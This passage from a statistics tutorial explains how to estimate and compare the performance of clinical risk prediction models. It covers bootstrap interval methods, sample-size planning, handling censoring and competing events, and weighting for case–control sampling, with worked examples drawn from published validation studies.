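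| Average risk 1% | 100 | 0.099 | 0.099 | 0.100 |
| Average risk 10% | 100 | 0.094 | 0.095 | 0.100 |
| Average risk 50% | 100 | 0.061 | 0.071 | 0.100 |
| Recalibrated ADNEX, 49% | 434 | 0.024 | 0.034 | 0.048 |

For cancer incidence over a few years, the Poisson formula is therefore good enough. In the breast cancer simulation by Guan and colleagues, 724 women developed the disease within five years. For the model that had generated the data, the bootstrap interval for the O/E ratio was 0.94 to 1.08, and the Poisson formula gives 0.94 to 1.09.

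If the model is miscalibrated, the terms $p_i/\mu-y_i/\pi$ no longer simplify, but an analyst can still calculate them using the sample averages for $\mu$ and $\pi$, then divide their standard deviation by $\sqrt n$ to get the standard error. For the original ADNEX predictions, the published summary figures give a standard error of about 0.025, and the bootstrap interval implies 0.024. The bootstrap also accounts for how $p$ and $y$ vary together, without any algebra, because it resamples each person's $p$ and $y$ as a pair.

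### Comparing two models on the same people

The data can show a difference in AUC between two models even when their intervals overlap. In a simulation by Guan and colleagues, BRCAPRO had an AUC of 0.67 (0.65 to 0.69), and the version with the Gail model's risk factors built in had an AUC of 0.69 (0.67 to 0.71). The combined model had the higher AUC in 99.9% of 1,000 resamples.

The reason is that both models were tested on the same women. A resample with many hard-to-predict cancers lowers both AUCs, and one with many easy ones raises both, so the difference between them varies less than either AUC does. If both AUCs have standard error $s$ and their correlation across samples is $r$, then

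$$\mathrm{SE}(\text{difference})=s\sqrt{2(1-r)}$$

Two separate 95% intervals stop overlapping only when the estimates are 3.92 $s$ apart, but the 95% interval for the difference excludes zero once they are 2.77 $s$ apart if $r=0$, or 1.24 $s$ apart if $r=0.8$. Overlap is therefore a poor test of whether two estimates differ when the samples are independent, and a much worse one when the models are tested on the same people. A correlation of around 0.8 would explain the result for the breast cancer models, although their published AUCs are too rounded to calculate the correlation precisely.

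The remedy is a small change to the algorithm. Give each person a predicted risk from both models, draw one resample, calculate the measure for both models on it, and record the difference:

```
for b = 1 to B:
    rows    = n numbers drawn from 1..n with replacement
    diff[b] = measure(pA[rows], y[rows]) - measure(pB[rows], y[rows])

interval = 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of diff
```

Drawing separate resamples for the two models would throw away the correlation and make the interval too wide.

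The standard error of the difference between two models' Brier scores is the standard error of the mean of the per-person differences in squared error. In the ten-person example, the original risks have a Brier score of 0.127 (standard error 0.063) and the halved risks have a score of 0.137 (standard error 0.085). Treating the scores as independent would give the difference a standard error of 0.106, but the paired calculation gives 0.046. The difference of −0.010 has an interval of about −0.10 to 0.08, so even with pairing, ten people are too few to tell whether the two sets of predictions differ in accuracy. For AUCs, the DeLong method has a paired version, and the *pROC* package (Robin, Turck and colleagues, 2011) includes tests for comparing AUCs.

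A higher E/O ratio isn't better or worse in itself. Dividing one model's ratio by the other's cancels $O$ and leaves $E_A/E_B$, which shows very precisely which model predicts more events, but not which prediction is closer to the truth. To compare calibration, one can record in each resample which model's log ratio is closer to zero. In the simulated data, the combined model's log ratio was closer to zero than BRCAPRO's in 97.8% of resamples.

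Some papers report the share of resamples in which one model performs better than another, instead of an interval for the difference. A 95% percentile interval for the difference excludes zero when one model performs better in more than about 97.5% of resamples, so a share of 95% or 96% is weaker evidence than it may sound. In the simulation, the five-year regression that combined BRCAPRO and the Gail model had a better Brier score than BRCAPRO in 96.1% of resamples, and the interval for its improvement just included zero (−0.02% to 0.25%).

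A share this close to the boundary also requires more resamples. The simulation error for a share of 96.1% is 0.6 percentage points with 1,000 resamples and 0.2 with 10,000.

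## When does the percentile interval fail, and how many events does it need?

In Van Calster and colleagues' analysis of ADNEX, an ovarian tumour model, the percentile intervals for the AUC, E/O ratio and Brier score are almost centred on their estimates. But the 95% percentile interval for the expected calibration error (ECE) after recalibration is plainly wrong, because it runs from 0.019 to 0.050 and excludes the estimate of 0.017.

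Percentile intervals have two weaknesses, bias and skewness. The ECE result comes from bias.

### Bias

The ECE tends to be too high because it averages the absolute gaps between predicted risks and event rates in groups of people, so chance errors don't cancel. If the 894 women form ten equal groups, a perfectly calibrated model with the same spread of risks would have an average ECE of up to about 0.029, so an ECE of 0.017 is not evidence of miscalibration.

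Resampling adds a second round of chance errors. Suppose the true gap in a group is zero and the group's event rate has a standard error of $s$. The gap in the sample then averages $0.8s$. In a resample, the event rate varies around the sample's rate with about the same standard error, so the gap combines two errors and averages $0.8\times\sqrt2\times s$, or $1.13s$. For the recalibrated ADNEX, adding noise of this size to gaps that average 0.017 gives resampled ECEs of roughly 0.03, near the middle of the published interval.

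The problem is smaller when real miscalibration is large compared with the noise. ADNEX had an ECE of 0.091 before recalibration, well inside the interval of 0.072 to 0.117.

Hesterberg explains that a percentile interval contains two copies of the bias, one from the original estimate and one from the resampling. Subtracting twice the bias from both ends would correct it. The flipped, or basic, interval from the previous section does roughly this. For the recalibrated ECE, it runs from 2 × 0.017 − 0.050 to 2 × 0.017 − 0.019, or −0.016 to 0.015. Unlike the percentile interval, it includes zero, but it extends to impossible negative values and still excludes the estimate of 0.017.

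A better check is to simulate outcomes from the predicted risks, so that the model is perfectly calibrated for those outcomes, and count how often the simulated ECE is at least as high as the observed one. If the analyst recalibrated the model on the same data, each simulation should repeat that step.

The AUC and the Brier score of a fixed model don't have this bias. The Brier score is a mean, so its average over all possible resamples equals the sample's score. The same is true of the AUC if we leave out resamples that contain only one outcome, because each pair of an event and a non-event in a resample is equally likely to be any such pair in the sample. The E/O ratio has a slight upward bias because it divides by the number of observed events, which varies between resamples. With 100 events and a rare outcome, resampled ratios average about 1% above the estimate, which is a tenth of a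 standard error.

### Skewness

Suppose everyone in a large study has the same low predicted risk, the model predicts ten cancers, and ten occur, so the E/O ratio is 1. The middle 95% of resamples have between 4 and 17 cancers, so the percentile interval runs from 10/17 to 10/4, or 0.59 to 2.50. The resampled ratios have a longer tail on the upper side, and the percentile interval keeps it there. The basic interval moves that tail to the lower side and runs from −0.50 to 1.41, even though the ratio can't be negative.

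The basic interval depends on the assumption that an estimate's error has the same distribution whatever the true value is. Counts violate this assumption because they vary more when their average is larger. If studies of this size averaged 18 cancers, the standard deviation would be 4.2, so a study with only ten would be unusual but possible. If they averaged two, the standard deviation would be 1.4, and a study with ten would be almost impossible. An interval for the average number of cancers should therefore extend further above ten than below it.

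The percentile interval does this, but not enough. It puts the average number of cancers between 4 and 17, while an exact calculation from the Poisson distribution gives 4.8 to 18.4. Both percentile limits are too low, so the limits for the E/O ratio, which divides by the number of cancers, are too high. The exact interval for the ratio is 0.54 to 2.09.

Hesterberg compares an estimate biased by 0.2 standard errors with a skewed estimate, the mean of a sample from a skewed population. The table gives the ends of 90% intervals as distances from the estimate, in standard errors.

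| Interval | Biased estimate | Skewed estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | −1.84 to 1.44 | −1.13 to 2.75 |
| Percentile | −1.44 to 1.84 | −1.43 to 1.81 |
| Basic | −1.84 to 1.44 | −1.81 to 1.43 |
| Estimate ± 1.64 standard errors | −1.64 to 1.64 | −1.64 to 1.64 |

The percentile intervals are nearly identical in the two cases, but the correct intervals are skewed in opposite directions. An analyst therefore can't tell from skewed resampled values which way the interval should be skewed. Hesterberg considers the percentile interval a reasonable compromise when nothing more is known. We do know more about the ECE, which is biased upwards.

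### Studentized, BCa and transformed intervals

The studentized interval, or bootstrap *t*, allows for a standard error that changes with the estimate. In each resample, the analyst calculates both the measure $\hat\theta^*$ and its standard error $\hat s^*$, and then

$$t^*=\frac{\hat\theta^*-\hat\theta}{\hat s^*}$$

The interval runs from $\hat\theta-t^*_{97.5}\,\hat s$ to $\hat\theta-t^*_{2.5}\,\hat s$, where $\hat s$ is the standard error in the original sample. The AUC, the Brier score and the log of the E/O ratio all have standard-error formulas, so the interval takes little extra work to compute. For a measure without a formula, each resample must itself be resampled to estimate its standard error. Using 10,000 resamples, with 200 more for each, requires two million calculations.

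BCa, short for "bias-corrected and accelerated", still takes its ends from the sorted resampled values but chooses different percentiles. It uses two numbers. The first, $z_0$, measures bias, and is the normal quantile of the share of resampled values below the estimate, counting ties as half. The second, $a$, measures how quickly the standard error changes with the true value. To calculate it, leave out each person in turn, recalculate the measure as $\hat\theta_{(i)}$, and call the average of these values $\bar\theta$:

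$$a=\frac{\sum_i(\bar\theta-\hat\theta_{(i)})^3}{6\left[\sum_i(\bar\theta-\hat\theta_{(i)})^2\right]^{3/2}}$$

The lower end of the interval is then the percentile

$$\Phi\left(z_0+\frac{z_0-1.96}{1-a(z_0-1.96)}\right)$$

and the upper end uses the same formula with +1.96 in place of −1.96. In the ten-cancer example, $z_0$ and $a$ are both about −0.05, and BCa uses the 1.1th and 95.4th percentiles instead of the 2.5th and 97.5th.

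A transformation corrects for skewness by moving the calculation to a scale on which the standard error is more stable. The usual choice for the E/O ratio is the logarithm. For an AUC of $A$, it is the log-odds, or logit:

$$\ln\frac{A}{1-A}\pm1.96\,\frac{\mathrm{SE}(A)}{A(1-A)}$$

Converting the ends back keeps them between 0 and 1. In the ten-person example from earlier sections, the interval for the AUC changes from an impossible 0.40 to 1.22 to 0.23 to 0.98. A transformation doesn't change the percentile interval, but it can greatly change the others. These are the results for ten expected and ten observed cancers:

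| Method | 95% interval for E/O |
|---|---|
| Percentile | 0.59 to 2.50 |
| Basic | −0.50 to 1.41 |
| Basic, log scale | 0.40 to 1.70 |
| 1.96 standard errors, log scale | 0.54 to 1.86 |
| Studentized, log scale | 0.56 to 2.00 |
| BCa | 0.56 to 2.00 |
| Exact Poisson | 0.54 to 2.09 |

The studentized and BCa intervals are closest to the exact interval. With 100 expected and 100 observed cancers, the choice of interval hardly matters, since the percentile interval is 0.83 to 1.23 and the exact interval is 0.82 to 1.23.

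BCa does not fix the interval for the ECE. At most 2.5% of the resampled values were below the estimate of 0.017, so $z_0$ is −1.96 or lower. Even if $a$ is zero, the lower end of the interval would be at or below the 0.0000002th percentile and the upper end at or below the 2.5th, so almost all the resampled values would lie above the interval.

### Perfect separation and influential people

If everyone with the event has a higher predicted risk than everyone without it, the AUC is 1 in the sample and in every resample, so the percentile interval runs from 1 to 1. None of the alternatives helps, because the DeLong standard error is zero, the logit is infinite, and BCa divides zero by zero. *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model* (Collins, Ogundimu and Altman, 2015) cites a published validation that had one event and reported a c statistic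 of 1.00 with an interval from 1.00 to 1.00.

When a model separates events from non-events perfectly in the sample, a more realistic lower limit for the AUC can be calculated from separate pairs of one event and one non-event. Let $m$ be the number of events or the number of non-events, whichever is smaller, so that the sample contains $m$ such pairs. If the true AUC is $A$, the chance that the event has the higher predicted risk in all $m$ pairs is at most $A^m$. Perfect separation requires this, so any AUC below $0.05^{1/m}$ would produce it less than 5% of the time. This limit is 0.97 with 100 events, 0.69 with eight and 0.05 with one, so the study with one event ruled out only AUCs below 0.05.

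A single person can also determine most of an interval. Suppose nine out of ten people with the event rank above everyone without it, and the tenth ranks below everyone. The AUC is 0.9. About a third of resamples leave out the tenth person and have an AUC of 1, while others include that person two or three times and have an AUC of 0.8 or 0.7, so the percentile interval is roughly 0.7 to 1. If the tenth person's outcome was recorded incorrectly, correcting it would reduce the interval's width to zero.

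One confident but wrong prediction can likewise dominate the logarithmic score, though it has less effect on the Brier score. But for a rare event, nearly all of the Brier score's variation comes from the few people who have the event. Analysts can look for people who have a large effect on a measure by recalculating it with each person left out in turn, which BCa requires anyway.

### Coverage in simulations

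Researchers measure an interval's coverage, or how often it contains the true value, by drawing many samples from a population where they know that value. Collins, Ogundimu and Altman did this with the records of more than two million patients in British general practices, testing six models for cardiovascular disease or diabetes. They drew 10,000 samples for each of 12 event counts from 5 to 1,000 and treated each model's performance in the full dataset as its true performance. Coverage for the c statistic became acceptable as the number of events approached 200.

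With 10,000 samples, they accepted only coverage within about 0.4 percentage points of 95%. That standard is strict, so an interval based on fewer events could fail it and still be useful. They also used standard errors rather than percentile intervals, and a version of the c statistic for follow-up data.

André, Heitz and colleagues (2026) tested bootstrap intervals in *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis*. They fitted a smooth distribution to each of 19 trained AI models' outputs on each of 12 image classification tasks, then drew thousands of samples from each distribution. The percentile interval was the most reliable across measures, and the basic interval was usually the worst. BCa had better coverage than the percentile interval for the AUC in small samples. But it failed badly for medians in a parallel set of image segmentation tasks, where its coverage fell as samples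 grew. Many users get BCa without choosing it because it is the default in SciPy, a popular Python library.

The basic interval did better than the others for average precision when the researchers averaged it across classes. Average precision approximates the area under the precision-recall curve, and its usual estimator is biased upwards. Flipping the interval helps when there is such a bias, as with the ECE. The researchers suggest this explanation but note that it doesn't account for the normal results they got when they pooled the classes.

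In a typical task, the AUC's percentile interval reached 92.5% coverage with about 25 images. A study may need more than that for a precise estimate, because the interval was still more than 0.05 wide with 1,000 images. The total number of images is also a poor guide when few of them show the condition. With test sets of 50 images, the interval for accuracy had unusually poor coverage only in datasets where some classes were much rarer than others.

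André and colleagues did not test the E/O ratio or the Brier score. The Brier score is a mean, though, and Hesterberg simulated intervals for the mean of strongly skewed (exponential) data. A 95% interval should miss the true value 2.5% of the time on each side. These are the sample sizes at which both sides came within a tenth of that target:

| Interval | Sample size needed |
|---|---|
| Studentized | 101 |
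| Percentile | 2,383 |
| Ordinary *t* interval | 4,815 |
| Basic | More than 8,000 |

Hesterberg's approximation for means also applies to a count of rare events, and therefore to the E/O ratio. With 100 events, the percentile interval for E/O should lie entirely above the true ratio in about 3.1% of studies and entirely below it in 1.9%. With 25 events, the figures are 3.6% and 1.4%. Total coverage stays near 95%, but the interval is more likely to overstate how much a model overestimates risk than to understate it. For most validation studies, this imbalance matters much less than the width of the interval.

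### How many events a study needs

For the E/O ratio, the binomial formula gives a quick answer. With an event rate of 5% and 100 events, the standard error of the log ratio is $\sqrt{0.95/100}$, or 0.097, and the limits are 0.83 and 1.21 times the estimate. To bring both limits within 10% of the estimate, a study needs

$$O=(1-\pi)\left(\frac{1.96}{\ln1.1}\right)^2\approx402$$

events, or about 8,000 people.

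For the AUC, researchers planning a study can't use the DeLong method because they have no data yet. The Hanley–McNeil formula, published in 1982, needs only an expected AUC, $A$, and the numbers of events and non-events:

$$\mathrm{SE}(A)=\sqrt{\frac{A(1-A)+(n_1-1)(Q_1-A^2)+(n_0-1)(Q_2-A^2)}{n_1n_0}}$$

Here $Q_1=A/(2-A)$ approximates the probability that two random people with the event both rank above one person without it, and $Q_2=2A^2/(1+A)$ approximates the probability that one person with the event ranks above two people without it. For ADNEX, the formula gives a standard error of 0.0102 and the bootstrap interval implies 0.0084, so the formula is accurate enough for planning. The table shows the results of both formulas for an event rate of 5% and an AUC of 0.75.

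| Events | People | Limits for E/O, as multiples of the estimate | Limits for the AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 500 | 0.68 to 1.47 | 0.75 ± 0.11 |
| 50 | 1,000 | 0.76 to 1.31 | 0.75 ± 0.08 |
| 100 | 2,000 | 0.83 to 1.21 | 0.75 ± 0.06 |
| 200 | 4,000 | 0.87 to 1.14 | 0.75 ± 0.04 |
| 400 | 8,000 | 0.91 to 1.10 | 0.75 ± 0.03 |

The Hanley–McNeil formula can also show when a published interval is suspiciously narrow. One study cited by Collins, Ogundimu and Altman tested a model of death after chest surgery on 155 patients, eight of whom died, and reported a c statistic of 0.95 (0.91 to 0.99). That interval implies a standard error of 0.02, but the formula gives 0.054. With the larger standard error, the interval calculated on the logit scale is 0.67 to 0.99.

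The usual rule of thumb, at least 100 events and preferably 200, comes partly from simulations by Collins, Ogundimu and Altman. An earlier review had found that just under half of external validations used fewer than 100 events, so following the rule would improve many studies. But the rule doesn't account for how common the event is, how much people's risks differ, or which measure the study needs to estimate precisely.

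The width of the interval also depends on the number of non-events. By the Hanley–McNeil formula, with 100 events and an AUC of 0.75, the interval is 0.11 wide if there are 1,900 non-events and 0.13 wide if there are 100. The simulations in *External validation of clinical prediction models* show the same pattern. For a common event, the interval for the c statistic was 0.14 wide with 100 events, and at least 700 events were needed to narrow it to 0.05.

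Tailored calculations start from a desired width for each measure. Researchers specify the expected event rate, AUC and distribution of predicted risks, usually from the development study, and calculate the sample size for each measure separately. The largest of these is the size of the study. The same article did this for its model that diagnoses blood clots:

| Measure | Target width | People | Events |
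|---|---|---|---|
| C statistic | 0.1 | 385 | 85 |
| Log of the E/O ratio | 0.2 | 1,379 | 302 |
| Calibration slope | 0.2 | 2,430 | 531 |

A study with 100 events would therefore be large enough for the c statistic but far too small for the slope. The number of events needed also depends on the model. For the same slope width of 0.2, Riley and colleagues calculated that their covid-19 model would need 918 events. They chose a width of 0.3, which needs 408 events, because the larger study would have made the calibration curves only slightly more precise. *Minimum sample size for external validation of a clinical prediction model* (Riley, Debray and colleagues, 2021) reports that 177 events would be enough for a model of mechanical heart valve failure. But only 1.8% of patients were expected to have the event, so the study would need 9,835 people.

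These calculations can be too cautious about the E/O ratio. The 182 events that Riley and colleagues require for a width of 0.22 match the binomial formula. Allowing for the spread of predicted risks, as in the previous section, lowers the number to about 137. This makes no difference when the slope determines the size of the study, but it does if researchers only want to know whether a model predicts the right number of events. (Anyone copying the software command printed in the article should check the target width for this ratio. The command has 0.12 instead of 0.22, which would take about 600 events.)

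Researchers who assume that the log-odds of the predicted risks are normally distributed can use simpler sample-size formulas. *Estimation of required sample size for external validation of risk models* (Pavlou, Qu and colleagues, 2021) gives these formulas for the c statistic, the calibration slope and calibration-in-the-large. It also gives the sample size needed to detect a difference from a target value, which is useful when a study must show that a model meets a minimum standard.

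All of these methods depend on guesses about the new population. If the covid-19 model's predicted risks spanned a narrower range than expected, the study would need more than 408 events. The methods also aim for the desired width on average, so an individual study can easily have a wider interval. *External validation of clinical prediction models* suggests the stricter alternative of choosing a sample size at which 95% of simulated studies have intervals no wider than the target.

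## What changes when follow-up, predictors or sampling are incomplete?

The formulas for the AUC, the E/O ratio and the Brier score all use each person's outcome at the prediction horizon. In most cohort studies, some of those outcomes are unknown because follow-up ends too early, a problem called censoring. For example, if a woman leaves a ten-year study after five years without cancer, nobody knows whether she developed it in the next five. The same problem arises if she joined only five years before the study ended.

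Recording her outcome as 0 would miss any later cancer. Leaving out people like her would over-represent events, because someone who has the event in year two has a known outcome from then on, while someone without the event has to be followed for all ten years.

In an invented example, 1,000 people each have a 10% risk over ten years, spread evenly over the period. After five years, 400 of them are due to move away, and their risk is the same as everyone else's.

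| What the study records | People | Ten-year outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Event in the first five years | 50 | Known |
| Left after five years without the event | 380 | Unknown |
| Event in the second five years | 30 | Known |
| No event in ten years | 540 | Known |

Of the 620 people with known outcomes, 80 had the event, which is 12.9% instead of 10%. If a model correctly gives everyone a risk of 10%, the expected number of events among these 620 is 62, so the E/O ratio is 0.78. If the analyst instead counts the 380 people who left as event-free, the expected number is 100, the observed number is still 80, and the ratio is 1.25.

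### Four ways to estimate the E/O ratio

*How to evaluate the calibration of a disease risk prediction tool* (Viallon, Bénichou and colleagues, 2007) compares four estimators. The first uses only people with known outcomes and gives the 0.78 above.

The second method includes everyone but counts each person's predicted risk only until they have the event, leave the study or reach the horizon. In the example, where risk builds up by one percentage point a year, the 540 people who stayed event-free contribute 54 expected events, the 380 leavers contribute 19, and the 80 people who had the event contribute 3.5. That makes 76.5 expected events against 80 observed, a ratio of 0.96.

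This method fails even when nobody leaves the study. Viallon and colleagues imagine 10,000 people followed for five years, with 100 events each year and a model that correctly predicts a risk of 1% a year. The 9,500 people without the event contribute 5% each, or 475 expected events. The 100 people who had it in the first year contribute at most 1% each, those in the second year 2%, and so on, which adds 15. The total is 490 expected events against 500 observed, so a perfect model gets a ratio of 0.98 instead of 1. The ratio is too low because the method reduces the expected risk of the people who had the event.

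The third method corrects this by using the full ten-year risk for everyone with a known outcome and cutting off only the risks of people who left. In the example it gives 81/80, or 1.01. The excess comes from 20 people who had the event early and contribute ten years of risk, although they would otherwise have left after five. Cutting off their risk at five years as well would give exactly 80 expected events. *iCARE* (Pal Choudhury, Maas and colleagues, 2020) describes software that can come close to this by cutting off risk at the end of follow-up, defined as the last contact or record linkage, not the diagnosis.

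The fourth method keeps everyone's ten-year risk and estimates how many events complete follow-up would have found. It uses the Kaplan–Meier estimator. At each time when events occur, this takes the share of people still under observation who get through without the event, and it multiplies these shares together. If $d_j$ of the $r_j$ people under observation have the event at time $j$, then

$$K=1-\prod_j\left(1-\frac{d_j}{r_j}\right),\qquad \frac EO=\frac{\sum_i p_i}{nK}$$

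where the product runs over all event times up to the horizon. In the example, 950 of 1,000 people get through the first five years and 540 of the remaining 570 get through the second. Multiplying the two shares gives 0.90, so $K$ is 10%, the estimated number of events is 100 and the ratio is 1.

The estimator assumes that people who leave have the same later risk as similar people who stay. If sicker people leave more often, it underestimates the number of events. It also can't recover the information lost when people leave, so the log ratio has a larger standard error. This standard error, which is the standard error of $K$ divided by $K$, is 0.110 in the example, compared with 0.095 if nobody had left.

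### How large the biases are

Viallon and colleagues simulated 1,000 cohorts of 20,000 people with a perfectly calibrated ten-year model. These are the results when 20% of outcomes were unknown:

| Method | Mean E/O, 10% event rate | Coverage | Mean E/O, 2.5% event rate | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known outcomes only | 0.893 | 0.3% | 0.893 | 31.3% |
| Risk cut off at follow-up | 0.953 | 46.2% | 0.992 | 96.5% |
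| Corrected cut-off | 1.004 | 96.3% | 1.005 | 96.8% |
| Kaplan–Meier | 1.001 | 95.1% | 1.004 | 96.6% |

The first method's bias depends on the share of unknown outcomes. It is just as large for the rarer event, where coverage is better only because the intervals are wider. The second method's bias depends on how common the event is. With a 10% event rate, the mean ratio was 0.950 even when every outcome was known.

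Viallon and colleagues cite the Nurses' Health Study validation of the Gail model as an example of the first method. That validation found an expected-to-observed ratio of 0.94, and some of the apparent underprediction may come from the method. They cite the validation by Costantino and colleagues in a prevention trial as an example of the second method. The second method's bias should be only about 1% when 2% or 3% of women develop cancer.

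They then applied all four methods to a breast cancer model by Rosner and Colditz, which uses age and reproductive history. The data came from E3N, a French cohort of 91,968 women, many of them teachers.

| Women | Outcomes unknown | Known only | Cut off | Corrected | Kaplan–Meier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 12% | 0.889 | 0.932 | 0.940 | 0.947 |
| Postmenopausal at entry | 12.5% | 0.635 | 0.672 | 0.678 | 0.682 |
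| Postmenopausal at entry or later | 51.5% | 0.417 | 0.591 | 0.597 | 0.595 |

Compared with the Kaplan–Meier estimate, the model predicted 5% too few cancers overall but 32% too few among women who were postmenopausal at entry. The published figures imply that it predicted about 14% too many in the rest of the cohort, so the two errors partly cancel in the overall result. Viallon and colleagues suspect that the model underestimates mainly because it leaves out hormone replacement therapy, which raises the risk of breast cancer.

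In the last row, women who reached menopause during the study entered the analysis at that point, and many therefore had less than ten years of follow-up left. With half of the outcomes unknown, using only the known ones lowers the ratio from about 0.60 to 0.42.

### When people die of something else first

A woman who dies of a heart attack cannot develop breast cancer later, so her outcome is known to be 0, unlike that of a woman who moves away. Statisticians call her death a competing event. An analyst who treats it as censoring in the Kaplan–Meier estimator assumes that she could still have developed the disease.

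Suppose 300 of 1,000 people die of other causes in the first five years, and 70 of the 700 survivors develop the disease in the next five. The ten-year risk of developing the disease is 70/1,000, or 7%. The Kaplan–Meier estimate is 70/700, or 10%, which is what the risk would be if nobody died of anything else. This estimate overstates $O$, so a model that correctly predicts 7% appears to underestimate risk, with an E/O ratio of 0.7.

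The Aalen–Johansen estimator avoids this by multiplying the share of people who have the event at each time by the probability of having reached that time with no event of either kind:

$$F=\sum_j S_{j}\,\frac{d_j}{r_j}$$

Here $S_j$ is the probability of being alive and free of the disease just before time $j$. In the example, $F$ is 0.7 × 70/700, or 7%. In the E/O ratio, $F$ replaces $K$.

The choice of estimator decided the verdict on the Kidney Failure Risk Equation, a model that international guidelines recommend. Ramspek, Teece and colleagues (2021), in *Lessons learnt when accounting for competing events in the external validation*, tested it on 13,489 Swedish patients with advanced kidney disease. Within five years, 2,764 of them had kidney failure and 3,357 died without it. The average predicted risk was 41%:

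| Five-year results | Deaths treated as censoring | Deaths treated as competing events |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated event rate | 41% | 31% |
| E/O (converted from O/E) | 1.00 | 1.32 |
| E/O, patients aged 70 or over | 1.19 | 1.75 |
| C-index | 0.829 | 0.814 |

The developers had also treated deaths as censoring, so the model predicted what the risk of kidney failure would be if nobody died first. A validation that makes the same assumption cannot detect the problem. One easily checked warning sign was that the Kaplan–Meier risks of kidney failure and of death added up to 120%. Among the tenth of patients with the highest predictions, the average predicted risk was 81%, but the estimated event rate was 58%. Ramspek and colleagues warn that such errors could lead doctors to prepare patients for dialysis unnecessarily.

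Discrimination barely changed, because the overestimation left most patients in the same order. The choice of estimator made less difference to calibration at two years, when fewer patients had died. The converted ratio was 0.94 when deaths were treated as censoring and 1.06 when they were treated as competing events.

### Weights for the AUC and the Brier score

The Kaplan–Meier method estimates a total, but the AUC and the Brier score need individual outcomes. The usual solution is inverse-probability-of-censoring weighting, which lets people with known outcomes stand in for similar people who left. Let $G(t)$ be the probability of still being under observation at time $t$, and $h$ the prediction horizon. The weights are

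$$w_i=\begin{cases}1/G(t_i)&\text{if person }i\text{ had the event at time }t_i\le h\\1/G(h)&\text{if person }i\text{ was event-free at }h\\0&\text{if person }i\text{ left before }h\text{ without the event}\end{cases}$$

In the 1,000-person example, $G$ is 1 for the first five years. It then falls to 570/950, or 0.6, because 380 of the 950 people who were still event-free left the study. The 50 early events each have a weight of 1. The 30 late events and the 540 people without the event each have a weight of 1/0.6, or about 1.67, so they count as 50 and 900 people. The weighted sample again has 1,000 people and 100 events.

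The weighted Brier score is

$$\mathrm{BS}=\frac1n\sum_i w_i(p_i-y_i)^2$$

For the model that gives everyone a 10% risk, the weighted score is 0.090, the same as with complete follow-up. Using only the 620 known outcomes would give 0.113. *The Brier Score under Administrative Censoring* (2019) shows that the weighted score has the same expected value as the uncensored score if $G$ is known.

For the AUC, each pair of a person with the event and a person without it gets the product of their weights:

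$$\mathrm{AUC}=\frac{\sum_{i:\,y_i=1}\sum_{j:\,y_j=0}w_iw_j\left[\mathbf 1(p_i>p_j)+\frac12\mathbf 1(p_i=p_j)\right]}{\sum_{i:\,y_i=1}\sum_{j:\,y_j=0}w_iw_j}$$

Leaving out people with unknown outcomes gives too little weight to late events. If early events are easier to predict, as they often are, the unweighted AUC is too high.

This AUC differs from Harrell's C-index, which Ramspek and colleagues report. The C-index also compares two people who both had the event, checking whether the one with the higher predicted risk had it sooner. In *Validation of prediction models in the presence of competing risks*, van Geloven, Giardiello and colleagues (2022) suggest the AUC when only the risk at one horizon matters.

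When there are competing events, someone who dies of another cause before the horizon counts as not having had the event and is weighted by $1/G$ at the time of death. $G$ falls only when people's follow-up ends for reasons other than the event or death. Van Geloven and colleagues used such methods to test a model of breast cancer recurrence on 1,000 Dutch patients aged 70 or over. Within five years, 103 had a recurrence and 187 died without one. The AUC was 0.71, the E/O ratio was 1.23 (converted from O/E), and the Brier score was 0.09, only 5.7% lower than it would be if everyone were given the same risk.

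The weights are accurate only if $G$ is estimated well. If older people leave more often, an analyst who uses one $G$ for everyone gives too little weight to the older people who stay, so $G$ should depend on age. Weights also become unstable when few people reach the horizon. If $G(h)$ is 0.02, each person who was event-free at the horizon counts as 50 people. If nobody has been followed that long, the analyst can't test the ten-year risk and has to use a shorter horizon.

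For calibration plots, van Geloven and colleagues recommend a smoothed curve and describe two ways to get one when some outcomes are unknown. The first replaces everyone's outcome, known or unknown, with a pseudo-observation. A person's pseudo-observation is the sample size $n$ times the estimated event rate for the whole sample, minus $n-1$ times the estimate without that person. In the example, someone who left after five years gets 0.053, which is the estimated risk over the remaining five years. A smoother can then treat these values like ordinary outcomes. The second fits a flexible regression model that relates the event to the predicted risks and allows for censoring.

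### When a study samples more cases than controls

Some predictors, such as genetic tests on stored blood, are too expensive to measure in everyone. Researchers often measure them in all the people who had the event (cases) and in a sample of those who did not (controls). If the whole cohort that the cases and controls came from is known, the design is called a nested case–control study.

Suppose a cohort of 1,000 people has 100 cases, and researchers keep all the cases but sample only 100 of the 900 controls at random. The AUC stays roughly the same because it doesn't depend on the ratio of cases to controls, but the E/O ratio and Brier score change substantially. If a model correctly gives everyone in the cohort a risk of 10%, the expected number of cases among the 200 sampled people is 20, but the observed number is 100. The E/O ratio falls from 1 to 0.2, and the Brier score rises from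 0.09 to 0.41.

To repair this, give each person a weight equal to one divided by their probability of being in the sample. Here cases get a weight of 1 and controls get a weight of 9. With weights $v_i$,

$$\frac EO=\frac{\sum_i v_ip_i}{\sum_i v_iy_i},\qquad \mathrm{BS}=\frac{\sum_i v_i(p_i-y_i)^2}{\sum_i v_i}$$

The expected number of events is then 100 × 0.10 + 9 × 100 × 0.10 = 100, so the expected-to-observed ratio returns to 1 and the Brier score to 0.09.

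The AUC needs weights too if the sampled controls don't represent all controls. Huang (2016), in *Evaluating and comparing biomarkers*, warns that the ordinary AUC can be severely biased when researchers match controls to cases. For example, if they choose controls of the same ages as the cases, age can no longer help the model separate the two groups. Huang corrects for this by weighting each case-control pair by the inverse of both people's sampling probabilities.

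Choosing controls at the time of each case, from people still at risk, also makes some people more likely to be chosen than others. If researchers choose $m$ controls for each case, and $n_j$ people are at risk when case $j$ occurs, the probability that they ever choose person $i$ is

$$1-\prod_j\left(1-\frac{m}{n_j-1}\right)$$

where the product includes only cases for which person $i$ was eligible. People with longer follow-up were eligible more often, so they should get smaller weights.

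Rentroia-Pacheco, Bellomo and colleagues (2024), in *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models*, tested these weights on a cohort where they already knew the full answer. They applied BOADICEA, a breast cancer model, to 4,377 women in Rotterdam, of whom 163 developed breast cancer within ten years. Then they drew 100 nested samples, each with all 163 cases and 163 controls:

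| Data | O/E | E/O | C-index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full cohort | 1.69 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| Nested samples, unweighted | 18.38 | 0.05 | 0.61 |
| Nested samples, weighted | 1.68 | 0.60 | 0.65 |

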